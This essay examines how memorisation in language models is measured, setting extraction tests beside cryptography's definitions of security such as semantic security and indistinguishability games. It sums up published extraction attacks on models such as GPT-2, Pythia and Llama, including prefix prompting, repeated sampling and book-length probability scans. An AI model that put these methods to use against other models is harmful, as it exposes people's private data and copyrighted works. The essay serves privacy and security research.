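# Exact extraction and partial leakage: what cryptography's definitions of security can teach the measurement of memorisation in language models

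## Memorisation in language models and the argument from cryptography

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting what comes next, one small piece at a time. Developers train the model by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until its predictions fit a huge collection of text, such as web pages, books and code. Most of what ends up in the weights holds across many documents, like grammar or common facts. But sometimes the weights also encode one particular document so closely that a user can get it back out, which researchers call memorisation.

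People measure memorisation for two main reasons, privacy and copyright. On privacy, Carlini (2025), in *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright*, gives the example of a hospital that trains a model on patient data and releases it, which lets an attacker query the model for someone's medical details. On copyright, Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, count more than one hundred pending lawsuits over generative AI. In November 2025 a Munich court found that OpenAI's ChatGPT incorporated a copy of song lyrics that had appeared in its outputs, while an English court decided the opposite about the image generator Stable Diffusion. Lawyers on both sides of such cases cite measurements that security researchers made for quite different purposes. This worries Carlini, who made several of those measurements.

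The usual measurement of memorisation checks whether a model can reproduce a training text exactly. Cryptographers once judged ciphers in a similar way, by whether an attacker could recover the whole key or the whole message. They abandoned that standard in the 1980s because a cipher can meet it and still reveal a great deal. Their modern definitions require that an attacker be unable to tell which of two messages was encrypted. Whether memorisation should be measured in a similar way depends a good deal on how language models generate text.

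### How a model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) describes as words or parts of words. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its fixed vocabulary. These probabilities add up to 1 and together form the next-token distribution. After "once upon a", a model whose training data includes fairy tales will probably give "time" the highest probability. After "Harry", it might give "Potter" a high probability and "Truman" a lower one.

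The software around the model uses a decoding rule to choose a token from the distribution. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt yields the same output every time, apart from small differences that hardware and numerical precision can introduce. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so the output varies between runs of the same model. Two common adjustments to sampling are temperature, which makes the distribution sharper or flatter, and top-k, which discards all but the k most probable tokens. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding. Whatever the rule, the software appends the chosen token to the text and runs the model again on the result.

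It follows that anyone with access to these probabilities can calculate how likely a model is to output a given text, without waiting for it to do so. The generation probability of a text after a given prompt is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on everything before it:

$$\Pr(y_1 \dots y_\ell \mid \text{prompt}) = \prod_{t=1}^{\ell} \Pr(y_t \mid \text{prompt},\, y_1 \dots y_{t-1})$$

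Suppose that one document in the training data contains the sentence "Alice's ID is 123 456 789", and that whoever issued the number picked its nine digits at random. How many tokens the number takes up depends on the model. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), OpenAI's recent open models and the newer versions of Meta's Llama have a single token for every number of one, two or three digits, whereas Alibaba's Qwen models use a token per digit. GPT-4o also splits runs of digits into groups of up to three, according to *TokEval* (2026). In a model with three-digit tokens, and leaving the spaces aside, Alice's ID is three tokens long. With invented but not outlandish probabilities, the calculation looks like this:

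| Text so far | Next token of the ID | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's ID is | 123 | 0.4 |
| Alice's ID is 123 | 456 | 0.9 |
| Alice's ID is 123 456 | 789 | 0.9 |

The product is 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.324, so someone who types "Alice's ID is" and samples a continuation will get the full number about one time in three. A blind guess at nine random digits succeeds one time in a billion.

Now suppose that "555", not "123", is the most probable first token, with a probability of 0.5. Greedy decoding picks "555", so Alice's ID never appears, however often anyone repeats the prompt. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) point out in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* that under greedy decoding every continuation has a generation probability of either 1 or 0. A generation probability therefore depends on the model, the prompt and the decoding rule.

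This happens with real text too. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, gave the open model Pythia 12B the first 50 tokens of a training text and looked at its probabilities for the next 50. The correct token ranked first for 36 steps in a row. At the next step it ranked second, so greedy decoding chose a different token and the output drifted from the original. With sampling from the top 40 tokens, the model produced the entire passage 16.2% of the time.

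The probability of generating a passage also falls quickly with length, because it is the product of the probabilities of the passage's tokens. If every token of a 50-token passage has a probability of 0.9, the whole passage has a probability of about 0.5%. At 0.99 per token, it is about 60%. A model that regularly reproduces long passages must therefore assign a probability close to 1 to nearly every token.

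### Membership, memorisation and extraction

Alice's document is called a member if it was in the training data. The model has memorised the document if its weights encode that specific text, beyond what the model would predict from general knowledge of language. Extraction occurs when somebody prompts the model and it outputs a text it has memorised.

Models do not memorise everything in their training data. Lemley and Cooper describe an experiment on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B in which a short snippet from the opening of the first Harry Potter novel was enough to generate a near-exact copy of all 304 pages. They tried a similar procedure on Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, which was also in Llama's training data, and got pages of plausible noir that did not follow the book. (The output did name the hero, James Stark, although the prompt had not. That may have come from the novel, or from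 any number of web pages about it.)

A failed extraction is weak evidence that a model has not memorised a text, since a different prompt might have worked. Cooper and colleagues have a better test. They compared Llama's generation probabilities for passages from *Killer Instinct*, another book in its training data, with those for passages from a newer book by the same author, published too late for Llama to have trained on it. The two sets of probabilities overlapped almost completely. Llama predicts *Killer Instinct* about as well as a book it never trained on, so there is almost no sign that it memorised *Killer Instinct*.

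People also cannot extract everything that a model has memorised. By the same kind of comparison, Cooper and colleagues found evidence that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. Yet only 12.3% of the book consisted of passages that a user could expect to extract word for word within 100,000 attempts. The other memorised passages had probabilities too high for general predictability to explain, but far too low for anyone to see them in practice.

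A test for memorisation can also overcount extraction. A model that completes "once upon a" with "time" has output text from its training data, but any competent model would do the same without having been trained on the particular book in question. Models will also repeat a paragraph that the user has just pasted into the prompt. Neither case is extraction, because neither depends on the model having memorised anything.

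Not everybody uses "memorisation" in this way. Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*, list about ten competing definitions, some of which equate memorisation with reproduction on demand. Kaplan, Mansour and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Perspective on Memorization and Reconstruction*, sort the definitions into two families. One counts an example as memorised if someone can extract it, the other if the model carries a lot of statistical information about it. They show that an example can count as memorised under one kind of definition but not the other, and they wonder whether information that nobody can extract should count as memorisation. Hartmann, Suri and colleagues (2023), in the survey *SoK*, instead treat extraction as a proxy for what the weights store, and one that inherently underestimates it. The wider usage, in which memorisation concerns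 the weights and extraction is one way of detecting it, is more convenient here because it lets us ask how much extraction, the usual detector, misses.

### The argument

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) gave an earlier example like Alice's ID in *The Secret Sharer*. They added one sentence, "My social security number is 078-05-1120", to five megabytes of financial news and trained a small language model on the result. When they prompted the model with "My social security number is 078-", greedy decoding produced the remaining digits.

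That is leakage at its plainest. But a model might also output "123 456" and then get the last three digits wrong. Or it might never print any part of Alice's number, and still give it a slightly higher probability than it gives to other nine-digit numbers. The argument from cryptography is about cases like these, and it has four premises:

1. Extraction tests are all-or-nothing.
2. Leakage short of full recovery can matter.
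3. Indistinguishability tests detect such leakage.
4. A model resembles a cipher closely enough for the lesson to carry over.

Therefore, researchers should measure memorisation by indistinguishability.

The complaint about all-or-nothing tests mainly concerns discoverable extraction, the most common method. The tester splits a training text into a prefix and a suffix, gives the model the prefix, and checks whether it produces the suffix. Hayes and colleagues object that this gives a "yes-or-no determination" from a single query. If the model answers "123 456 788", one digit away from Alice's ID, the tester records the same failure as if it had produced unrelated text.

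A near miss matters partly because it makes the rest easy to guess. An attacker who learns the first six digits of Alice's ID has a thousand candidates left instead of a billion, and many systems allow a thousand guesses. We should also expect near misses from a model that has memorised a number. When Carlini and colleagues planted "The random number is 281265017" in a training set and ranked the alternatives by probability, the runner-up was 281265117, and the candidates just below it were also slight variants. Sometimes an attacker can learn something private without extracting any of the text. Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, a survey of privacy attacks on machine-learning models, mention a model whose training data consists of the clinical records of patients with an infectious disease. Anyone who can establish that a person's record was in that data learns that the person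 was infected.

An indistinguishability test measures this kind of leakage with a guessing game. In the version known as membership inference, a referee flips a coin to decide whether to give the attacker a text from the training data or a similar text from outside it. The attacker, who can use the model, must say which it is. Without the model, the attacker would be right half the time, so doing reliably better means that the model leaks something. Salem and colleagues trace these games to cryptography, which is also the source of the usual score, called the advantage. It is twice the success rate minus one, so it is 0 for pure guessing, 0.5 for an attacker who is right three times in four, and 1 for an attacker who is always right.

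The game can also be about a detail within a text. The referee might show the attacker two numbers, 123 456 789 and 604 271 935, and ask which is Alice's ID. If the model gives the true ID even a modestly higher probability, an attacker who can read the probabilities can do better than random guessing, even though no realistic amount of prompting would make the model print the number. Such a win may reveal little. Hartmann and colleagues point out that a successful membership attack shows that the model has memorised something about a text without showing what.

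The comparison with a cipher is the least technical of the premises and the hardest to pin down. A cipher uses a secret key to turn a message into a ciphertext, which an eavesdropper may then study. In the comparison, the training data corresponds to the message and the trained model to the ciphertext. Extracting a document corresponds to recovering a message, and membership inference corresponds to telling apart two cases that a secure cipher would make look alike. The premise also includes the claim that cryptographers' reasons for giving up the all-or-nothing standard apply to testing language models.

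How closely language models must resemble ciphers for the argument to work depends on its conclusion. A bold proponent would replace extraction tests with indistinguishability tests, much as the newer definitions replaced the old standard for ciphers. A more cautious one would claim only that an extraction rate on its own is an incomplete report of memorisation, which requires a much looser resemblance.

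People already act on something like the bold version. Liu, Evans and Xiong (2026) observe in *Beyond Indistinguishability* that good indistinguishability results are widely taken as a sign that a model is safe from memorisation risks in general. They reject this inference and argue that such results are neither necessary nor sufficient for preventing extraction. Evans also co-authored both the Salem and the Hartmann surveys, so the objection comes from someone who helped bring the cryptographers' games into the field.

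## Why cryptographers stopped defining security as key recovery

In a symmetric cipher, the simplest kind, the sender and receiver share a secret key. Cryptographers usually assume that an eavesdropper who intercepts the ciphertext also knows the encryption and decryption procedures and lacks only the key.

Anyone who finds a cipher's key can read every message encrypted with it, so it seemed natural to judge a cipher by how well it protects the key. Bellare and Rogaway's *Introduction to Modern Cryptography* (2005) describes the classical test, in which an attacker gets a number of messages with their ciphertexts and tries to work out the key. The cipher passes if the best attack would need too many examples or too much computing time to be practical. This kind of attack, called key recovery, succeeds only if it finds the whole key.

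### A ladder of failed definitions

An encryption scheme can keep its key secret and still reveal the message. For example, if a "cipher" ignores its key and outputs the message unchanged, anyone can read the message, but nobody can work out the key because the output doesn't depend on it. Katz and Lindell report in *Introduction to Modern Cryptography* that they have often asked students to define secure encryption, and that the first answer tends to be that no attacker can find the key, a definition this cipher meets.

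The students then propose that no attacker can find the message. This rules out message recovery, an attack that succeeds only if it finds the whole message, but a cipher can resist such attacks while revealing most of what it should hide. Bellare and Rogaway construct an example from AES, a standard cipher that encrypts 128 bits at a time. Their cipher takes a 256-bit message, encrypts the first half with AES and appends the second half unencrypted. Finding the key is exactly as hard as it is for AES. Finding the whole message is also hard because half of it is encrypted, but anyone can read the other half. Katz and Lindell raise the visible share to 90% and apply the idea to an employment contract. Most of a contract is standard text, so encrypting the rest is pointless if the salary falls in the visible part.

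Requiring that no attacker can find any single character of the message is still too weak. This rules out the half-visible contract, but a ciphertext could hide every digit of the salary and still reveal whether it is above or below $100,000. In a similar example from Bellare and Rogaway, a client sends a stockbroker a string of bits, one for each stock on an agreed list, with 1 meaning "buy". If the ciphertext reveals the sum of the bits, an eavesdropper learns how many stocks the client is buying without learning which.

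The students next propose that no attacker can learn anything *meaningful* about the message. But somebody must then decide what is meaningful, and the designer of a cipher cannot foresee everything people will use it for. Katz and Lindell's final definition therefore drops the word and requires that no attacker can compute any function of the message from the ciphertext. A function here is anything the message determines, such as its first letter, whether the salary it contains exceeds $100,000, or the entire text.

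These counterexamples matter even though no competent designer would build a cipher that prints half the message. Bellare and Rogaway say they often hear this objection and that it misses the point. A definition of security exists so that people can rely on any cipher that meets it, and these ciphers meet the definitions. Partial leaks also occur in serious designs. Shamir, Rivest and Adleman, the inventors of the RSA cipher, proposed a way to play poker over the telephone with encrypted cards. Goldwasser and Micali (1984), in *Probabilistic Encryption*, recount that Richard Lipton found an easy way to compute one bit of information about the hidden cards. One bit can distinguish a red card from a black one, which is enough to give a poker player an advantage.

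### What the attacker already knows

An attacker who "learns nothing" from a ciphertext may still have some idea what the message is. If an eavesdropper knows that a client will send either "buy" or "sell", a blind guess will be right half the time, and no cipher can prevent that. A definition of security therefore has to separate what the ciphertext reveals from what the attacker already knew or could have guessed. The prior is the probability of guessing a secret before seeing anything that might leak it.

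Claude Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, had solved this problem in 1949. He called a cipher perfectly secret if, after intercepting a ciphertext, the eavesdropper should assign every possible message the same probability as before. In symbols, for every message $m$ and every ciphertext $c$ that can occur,

$$\Pr(m \mid c) = \Pr(m)$$

One coin flip is enough to build such a cipher for a single order. The client and the broker secretly share the result. If it was heads, the client sends the true order, and if it was tails, the opposite. An eavesdropper who thinks there is a 70% chance that the client wants to buy intercepts "sell". The client would send "sell" half the time whether the true order was "buy" or "sell", so the chance of "buy" is still 70%. This holds even if the eavesdropper has unlimited computing power.

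The client needs a fresh coin flip for the next order. If the client reused the first one, an eavesdropper who saw the first trade go through could decode the second message. Shannon proved that perfect secrecy always requires at least as many possible keys as possible messages, so in practice the key must be as long as everything the parties will ever send. Most people need to encrypt far more than that allows, so later cryptographers kept Shannon's comparison of what an attacker knows before and after seeing the encrypted message, but limited the attacker to a feasible amount of computation.

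### When the attacker can encrypt too

Public-key encryption, which Diffie and Hellman introduced in 1976, made guessable messages a bigger problem. The receiver publishes the encryption procedure so that strangers can send secret messages, and keeps only the decryption procedure private. In the early schemes, the encryption procedure was deterministic, so the same message always produced the same ciphertext. Their security relied on the procedure being hard to reverse.

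An attacker may be able to recover a message without reversing the encryption. Sloan (1986), in *The Notion of Security for Probabilistic Public-key Cryptosystems*, gives the example of a sender whose message is one of the numbers from 0 to 10. The attacker encrypts all eleven with the published procedure and checks which result matches the intercepted ciphertext. In a toy version of RSA, the sender might cube the message, divide by 33 and send the remainder. An attacker who intercepts 13 can try each candidate and find that 7 matches, because its cube is 343, which leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 33. Real RSA replaces 33 with a number hundreds of digits long, but the attack still works because it doesn't involve factoring that number. An encrypted salary would be just as exposed if it were known to be a multiple of $1,000 between zero and $300,000, since the attacker would have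 only 301 values to try.

A cipher could be impossible to invert on a random input and still fail to keep a salary secret. An attacker could learn the salary without finding the decryption key or any general method for recovering messages.

Symmetric ciphers have a milder form of the problem, since someone without the key cannot encrypt the candidate messages. Bellare and Rogaway describe a missile command centre that sends only two messages, "fire" and "don't fire", under a deterministic cipher. An eavesdropper who sees a missile launch just after a certain ciphertext is sent will recognise the order the next time it goes out.

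Goldwasser and Micali's remedy was to make encryption random, so that each message has many possible ciphertexts. Their scheme encrypts one bit at a time. The receiver publishes a number $n$, the product of two secret primes, and a second number $y$. To send a 0, the sender picks a random number $x$ and sends the remainder of $x^2$ on division by $n$. To send a 1, the sender does the same with $yx^2$. The receiver chooses $y$ so that the remainder is always a square modulo $n$ when the bit is 0 and never when it is 1. Telling the two cases apart is easy for someone who knows the primes and, as far as Goldwasser and Micali knew, infeasible for anyone else. Encrypting all the candidates no longer helps an attacker, whose random numbers will almost certainly differ from the sender's. The drawback is that each bit of the message becomes a number as long as $n$.

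### Semantic security

Randomness rules out one attack, but Goldwasser and Micali wanted a definition that would rule out every way of getting partial information. They first set one out in *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker Keeping Secret All Partial Information* (1982), where they compare the older schemes to a handkerchief over the face. Strangers can't identify the wearer, but the wearer's mother can, and even strangers can see the wearer's height and hair colour.

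Their definition, which they named semantic security in the 1984 paper, compares two guessing games. Suppose that 60% of a firm's contracts carry a salary below $100,000. In one game, the attacker must say whether a randomly chosen contract is below that line without seeing anything. The best strategy is to say "below" every time, which is right 60% of the time. In the other game, the attacker also gets an encryption of the contract. The cipher is semantically secure if the ciphertext gives no feasible attacker a noticeably better chance, whatever the attacker is trying to find out and however likely the various messages are. As a formula, for every feasible attacker $A$ and every function $f$,

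$$\Pr[A(c) = f(m)] \le p_f + \varepsilon$$

Here $c$ is an encryption of the random message $m$, $p_f$ is the probability of the most likely value of $f(m)$ (60% in the example), and $\varepsilon$ is a margin too small to matter in practice. The 1982 version covered only yes-or-no properties that are easy to compute, while the 1984 version covers any function, including ones that no computer could evaluate.

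Semantic security means that a ciphertext does not help any feasible attacker compute anything about the message beyond its length. The definition makes an exception for length because a long message generally produces a long ciphertext, and cryptographers do not normally require encryption to hide this.

### The indistinguishability game

Semantic security says what people want from encryption, but it is awkward to check, because it ranges over every function and every distribution of messages. In the 1984 paper, Goldwasser and Micali gave a second definition that avoids both. It has one program search for two messages whose encryptions another program can tell apart. The cipher is secure if no feasible pair of programs succeeds. Cryptographers now usually present this as a game between an attacker and a referee:

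1. The referee generates the keys and, if the cipher is a public-key one, publishes the encryption procedure.
2. The attacker picks two messages of equal length, $M_0$ and $M_1$.
3. The referee flips a fair coin, encrypts $M_0$ or $M_1$ accordingly, and hands over the ciphertext.
4. The attacker does whatever computation is feasible and says which message the referee encrypted.

The game gives the attacker a great deal of help, since they know both messages in full and have only one bit left to find out. The coin flip also fixes the prior, so a blind guess is right exactly half the time, whatever the two messages are and however rarely anyone would send them.

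The attacker's score is again the advantage. Bellare and Rogaway define it as the difference between how often the attacker answers "$M_1$" when that is correct and how often the attacker gives the same answer when it is wrong:

$$\text{Adv}(A) = \Pr[A \text{ says } M_1 \mid M_1 \text{ encrypted}] - \Pr[A \text{ says } M_1 \mid M_0 \text{ encrypted}]$$

An attacker who says "$M_1$" every time scores 1 − 1 = 0. One who says it 80% of the time when it is true and 30% of the time when it is false has an advantage of 0.5. Because the coin is fair, that attacker is right in ½ × 80% + ½ × 70% = 75% of games. The same calculation with letters in place of numbers leads to the simpler formula from the previous section:

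$$\text{Adv}(A) = 2 \Pr[A \text{ is right}] - 1$$

An attacker on a symmetric cipher cannot encrypt messages alone, so Bellare and Rogaway let the attacker submit a series of message pairs. The referee encrypts either the left message of every pair or the right message of every pair. The attacker can then defeat any cipher that always encrypts the same message in the same way, by submitting the pair (X, Y) and then the pair (Y, Y). If the two ciphertexts are identical, the referee is encrypting the right-hand messages. Otherwise it is encrypting the left-hand ones, so two queries give the attacker an advantage of 1.

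A good cipher keeps the attacker's advantage far too small for a person to notice. Bellare and Rogaway consider someone who encrypts about a billion one-kilobyte messages with AES in a standard randomised mode. Under a plausible assumption about AES, this advantage is at most $1/2^{55}$, or about one in 36 quadrillion.

### Why the two definitions agree

A game about telling two messages apart protects every function of every message, because any attacker who breaks semantic security can be used to win the game. Suppose an attacker can tell from a ciphertext whether a salary is below $100,000 with 90% accuracy, when a blind guess would be right only 60% of the time. A player of the indistinguishability game draws two contracts of equal length at random, submits them as $M_0$ and $M_1$, and passes the referee's ciphertext to the attacker. If the attacker's answer fits $M_1$, the player guesses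 $M_1$, and otherwise $M_0$.

The answer fits $M_1$ 90% of the time when the referee encrypts $M_1$, but at most 60% of the time when the referee encrypts $M_0$, because that ciphertext does not depend on $M_1$ and the answer can do no better than a blind guess. The player's advantage is therefore at least 0.3. So if nobody can win the game, nobody can read salaries, and the same construction works for any other function of the message.

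Conversely, if an attacker can tell encryptions of two particular messages apart, the cipher is not semantically secure. Suppose a sender sends one of those two messages, each with equal probability. A guess at which one was sent is right half the time without the ciphertext, and the attacker does better with it. Which one was sent is a function of the message, so the ciphertext has helped the attacker compute a function of the message, which semantic security rules out.

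Goldwasser and Micali proved that indistinguishability implies semantic security. Sloan, partly in joint work with Micali, proved the converse after repairing some technical mismatches between the original definitions. He also proved both equivalent to an information-theoretic definition by Yao. Under Yao's definition, a cipher is secure if sending a batch of messages to a receiver with limited computing power takes as many bits when the receiver already has the ciphertexts as when it does not. Sloan takes the equivalence of such different definitions as evidence that they capture the right notion. That seems fair, although all three concern attackers who only eavesdrop, and cryptographers have since added stronger definitions for attackers who can also get ciphertexts decrypted.

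Anyone who can find the key can decrypt the referee's ciphertext, see which message it contains and win the indistinguishability game every time. A cipher that is secure in this game therefore resists key recovery, and a similar argument shows that it resists the recovery of whole messages. But a cipher can resist key recovery and still be insecure, as the cipher that prints half its message shows.

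### Every feasible attacker

Katz and Lindell give the general form of a modern security definition as "no adversary of a specified power can achieve a specified break". The older standards defined the break wrongly. Specifying the adversary's power matters just as much. The definition limits what the attacker can do, for example by capping computing time, but assumes nothing about the attacker's strategy, so security has to hold against every strategy within those limits, including ones that nobody has thought of yet.

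One successful attack therefore proves a cipher insecure, but a failed attack rules out only that attack. A hundred failures prove little if they all used similar methods. Boneh and Shoup (2016) similarly warn in *A Graduate Course in Applied Cryptography* that no amount of unit testing, which checks software piece by piece, will uncover a security vulnerability.

Cryptographers use proofs to avoid having to enumerate every possible attack. Goldwasser and Micali showed that any feasible attacker who could tell two encryptions apart under their scheme could also be used to feasibly tell squares from non-squares modulo $n$. If that problem is as hard as they assumed, no such attacker exists. The guarantee depends on both that assumption and a correct description of the attacker's powers. Katz and Lindell mention ciphers with valid security proofs that attackers broke on smart cards by measuring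 how much electricity the card used. The proofs did not cover attackers who could take such measurements.

### The correspondence with a language model

When cryptography's definitions are applied to language models, the training text corresponds to the message and the trained model to the ciphertext, but the key has no obvious counterpart. An extraction test succeeds only when the model outputs the training text, so it tests message recovery. Its only similarity to key recovery is that both are all-or-nothing.

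The counterexamples relevant to extraction are therefore the ones to definitions stronger than key recovery. A model that outputs the first six digits of Alice's ID and gets the last three wrong is like the cipher that leaves half its message in plain view. A model that never prints any of the number but gives it a higher probability than other nine-digit numbers is more like the contract whose ciphertext hides every digit of the salary but still reveals whether it is above or below $100,000.

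## Extraction tests and what they count

In discoverable extraction, the prefix test described earlier, the tester usually gives the model the first 50 tokens of a training passage and lets it generate 50 more with greedy decoding. The passage counts as extracted only if the new tokens match the next 50 tokens of the original exactly. In symbols, if $\text{Gen}(x)$ is the text that the model generates after $x$, a passage with prefix $x$ and suffix $s$ is discoverably extractable if

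$$\text{Gen}(x) = s$$

In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) ran this test on the GPT-Neo models, which were trained on the Pile, a public collection of about 800 gigabytes of text. They tested samples of about 50,000 passages, because testing the whole Pile on the largest model, which has six billion weights, would have taken one graphics processor more than 30 years. They concluded that this model had memorised at least 1% of the Pile.

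That figure depends on the prompt as well as the model. In a sample that deliberately over-represented duplicated passages, Carlini and colleagues could extract 33% of passages with a 50-token prefix and 65% with a 450-token prefix. But *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks* (More, Ganesh and Farnadi, 2024) reports that some passages could be extracted with a short prefix but not a long one, and others from a smaller model or an earlier saved version but not the final one. An attacker who combined several prompts and versions could extract up to twice as much as the usual single test would suggest.

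### Attackers who do not have the text

Someone who runs the prefix test already has the text they are trying to extract, but a real attacker usually does not. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses a separate term, extractable memorisation, for training text that an attacker can obtain without access to the training data.

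In 2021, Carlini and others carried out the first large attack of this kind. They prompted OpenAI's GPT-2 with short snippets from the internet, then searched for its outputs on Google by hand. They confirmed about 600 memorised examples, a tiny fraction of GPT-2's 40 gigabytes of training data. The prefix test on GPT-Neo then gave a much higher figure, 1%. Either prompts taken from the training data work far better than any an attacker would have, or the 2021 attack had produced far more training text than anyone could confirm by hand.

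Nasr and colleagues repeated an earlier attack on nine models with public training data. They prompted each model with random five-token snippets of Wikipedia, generated a billion tokens, and searched the training data for any run of 50 tokens that also appeared in the output. They chose 50 because recent news articles, apart from direct quotations, shared no run longer than 25 tokens with older training data, and they doubled that to be safe. Each model yielded between about 365,000 and 2.9 million distinct 50-token runs, so the earlier attack had mostly worked, although nobody had been able to check its results.

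They also compared the two kinds of extraction on the same passages, using the six-billion-weight GPT-Neo model:

| | Prefix test succeeds | Prefix test fails |
|---|---|---|
| Attack without the training text succeeds | 1,799 | 618 |
| Attack without the training text fails | 3,211 | 11,019 |

The attack recovered just over a third of the passages that the prefix test had found. It also recovered 618 that the prefix test had missed, about a quarter of all the passages the attack recovered. These 618 passages show that discoverable extraction is not an upper bound on what an attacker could get, though researchers often treat it as one. Nasr and colleagues suspect that the prefix test missed them because it uses greedy decoding, which produces only one continuation for each prefix.

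Prompting a model with prefixes from its training data is a poor guide to how much of that data ordinary users, who are not attacking the model, will see. It can overestimate or underestimate the amount. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, compared training prefixes with ordinary sentences as prompts, using three models whose complete training data they could search. After ordinary sentences, at most 0.03% of outputs were at least 50 tokens long and appeared in full in the training data, compared with 0.14% to 0.52% after training prefixes. But when they gave the models no prompt, or a single common word, the models reproduced about as much training text as after a prefix, or more, in three of the four pairings of model and training data. Most of this text was duplicated licences, code and templates, which few people would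 object to a model reproducing.

### Counting the tries

A user can also prompt the model more than once. Hayes and colleagues allow for this with probabilistic extraction, which replaces the single greedy attempt with the probability $p_z$ that the model generates the suffix of a passage $z$. One run of the model over the whole passage is enough to calculate $p_z$.

If one try succeeds with probability $p_z$, then $n$ independent tries all fail with probability $(1-p_z)^n$. The text therefore appears at least once with probability

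$$1 - (1 - p_z)^n$$

The first section described a passage that Pythia 12B never produced under greedy decoding but produced 16.2% of the time with sampling. A single try with sampling fails with probability 0.838, and ten tries all fail with probability $0.838^{10}$, or about 17%, so a user who tries ten times has an 83% chance of getting the passage. Reaching 99% takes 27 tries.

Hayes and colleagues call a passage $(n, p)$-discoverably extractable if $n$ tries produce it at least once with probability $p$ or more. The Pythia passage meets this definition for $n = 10$ and $p = 0.8$, but not for $n = 10$ and $p = 0.9$. Hayes and colleagues don't recommend values for $n$ and $p$, because a risk that is tolerable for a stock phrase may not be tolerable for a phone number. Needing several tries is also little obstacle to an attacker who can check the answer, for example by calling the number.

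The choice of $n$ and $p$ makes a large difference. On 10,000 emails from the Enron corpus, which is part of the Pile, greedy decoding extracted 1.3% from Pythia 2.8B, while sampling from the top 40 tokens could extract up to 9.04%, given enough tries. Matches with emails from outside the training data stayed close to zero until the number of tries reached the tens of thousands. With few tries and a strict standard of success, greedy decoding extracts more. If a passage had to appear with 99.9% probability, sampling needed more than 169 tries to match the greedy rate.

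If each token of a 50-token passage has a probability of 0.9, greedy decoding produces the passage every time, but sampling produces it only about once in 200 tries. The greedy test can therefore exaggerate how often a casual user would get a passage, and it can also miss text that a persistent user would get. It can even rank models wrongly. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate on the emails than GPT-Neo 1.3B, but a lower probabilistic rate at every number of tries for the same $p$.

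*Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) adapts the measure to models that fill in tokens over several steps instead of generating them from left to right. The adapted measure multiplies the probabilities of the correct tokens, each taken at the step where the model fills that token in.

Generation probabilities can also be used to measure how stable an extraction result is when the prompt changes. Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* by placing another document before the prefix, as happens when a chatbot looks something up before answering. They used 50,000 web passages and three models. Passages with probabilities far above their threshold nearly always stayed above it, and most changes occurred among passages close to it. The extra document moved some passages above the threshold, but more often moved them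 below it. The threshold was only roughly one in nine million for a 32-token suffix, so a user would never see many of the passages that crossed it.

Probabilistic extraction partly answers the complaint that extraction tests are all-or-nothing. It gives a passage a score between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no, but the score, $p_z$, is still the probability of producing the entire suffix. In cryptographic terms, $p_z$ is the success rate of message recovery, and it can be the same for very different leaks. Suppose two models have trained on Alice's nine-digit ID, 123456789, both with three digits to a token. The first gives 123 and 456 a probability of 1 each and treats all 1,000 possible endings as equally likely, so it gives 789 a probability of 0.001. The second gives each of the three tokens a probability of 0.1. Both have a $p_z$ of 0.001, but the first model produces the first six digits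 every time it is prompted, while the second produces them about once in a hundred tries.

### Whole books

An average extraction rate can also hide large differences between works, which matters when the question is whether a model has copied a particular book. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) therefore ran probabilistic extraction along the full length of individual books. They computed the probability of the second half of a 100-token window given the first half, then moved the window forward ten characters and repeated the calculation. For *The Great Gatsby*, this gives about 27,000 windows.

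They assumed sampling from the top 40 tokens and counted a suffix as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%. A 50-token suffix reaches that threshold only if the geometric mean of its token probabilities is at least about 87%, which is very high for prose that a model has not seen. Windows from books published after training fell far below the threshold, apart from boilerplate and famous quotations.

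The study covered 200 books and 14 open-weight models, meaning models whose weights anyone can download. The books came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 titles that circulated on file-sharing networks and that Meta used to train its Llama models. Cooper and colleagues picked half of their sample at random and chose the other half to include popular books, obscure ones and works by authors who were suing Meta. For each book they calculated coverage, the share of its characters that fall inside at least one suffix whose probability reaches a given level:

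| Model | Book | Coverage at 1% or more | At 10% or more | At 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* (first novel) | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* (first novel) | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* (first novel) | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

On random passages from Books3, the extraction rate for Llama 3.1 70B was only about 0.6%, and its coverage of most of the 200 books was below 2% even at the 0.1% threshold. But it had memorised effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*. Its coverage of *The Alchemist* was about 49%, compared with 4% and 6% for similarly large models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, although all three models had trained on both books. A company can therefore cite a low average rate accurately even when its model has memorised a particular author's novel.

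These percentages also depend on prefix length. Coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* in Llama 3.1 70B rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prefixes to nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes. But long stretches of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* were not extracted at any prefix length.

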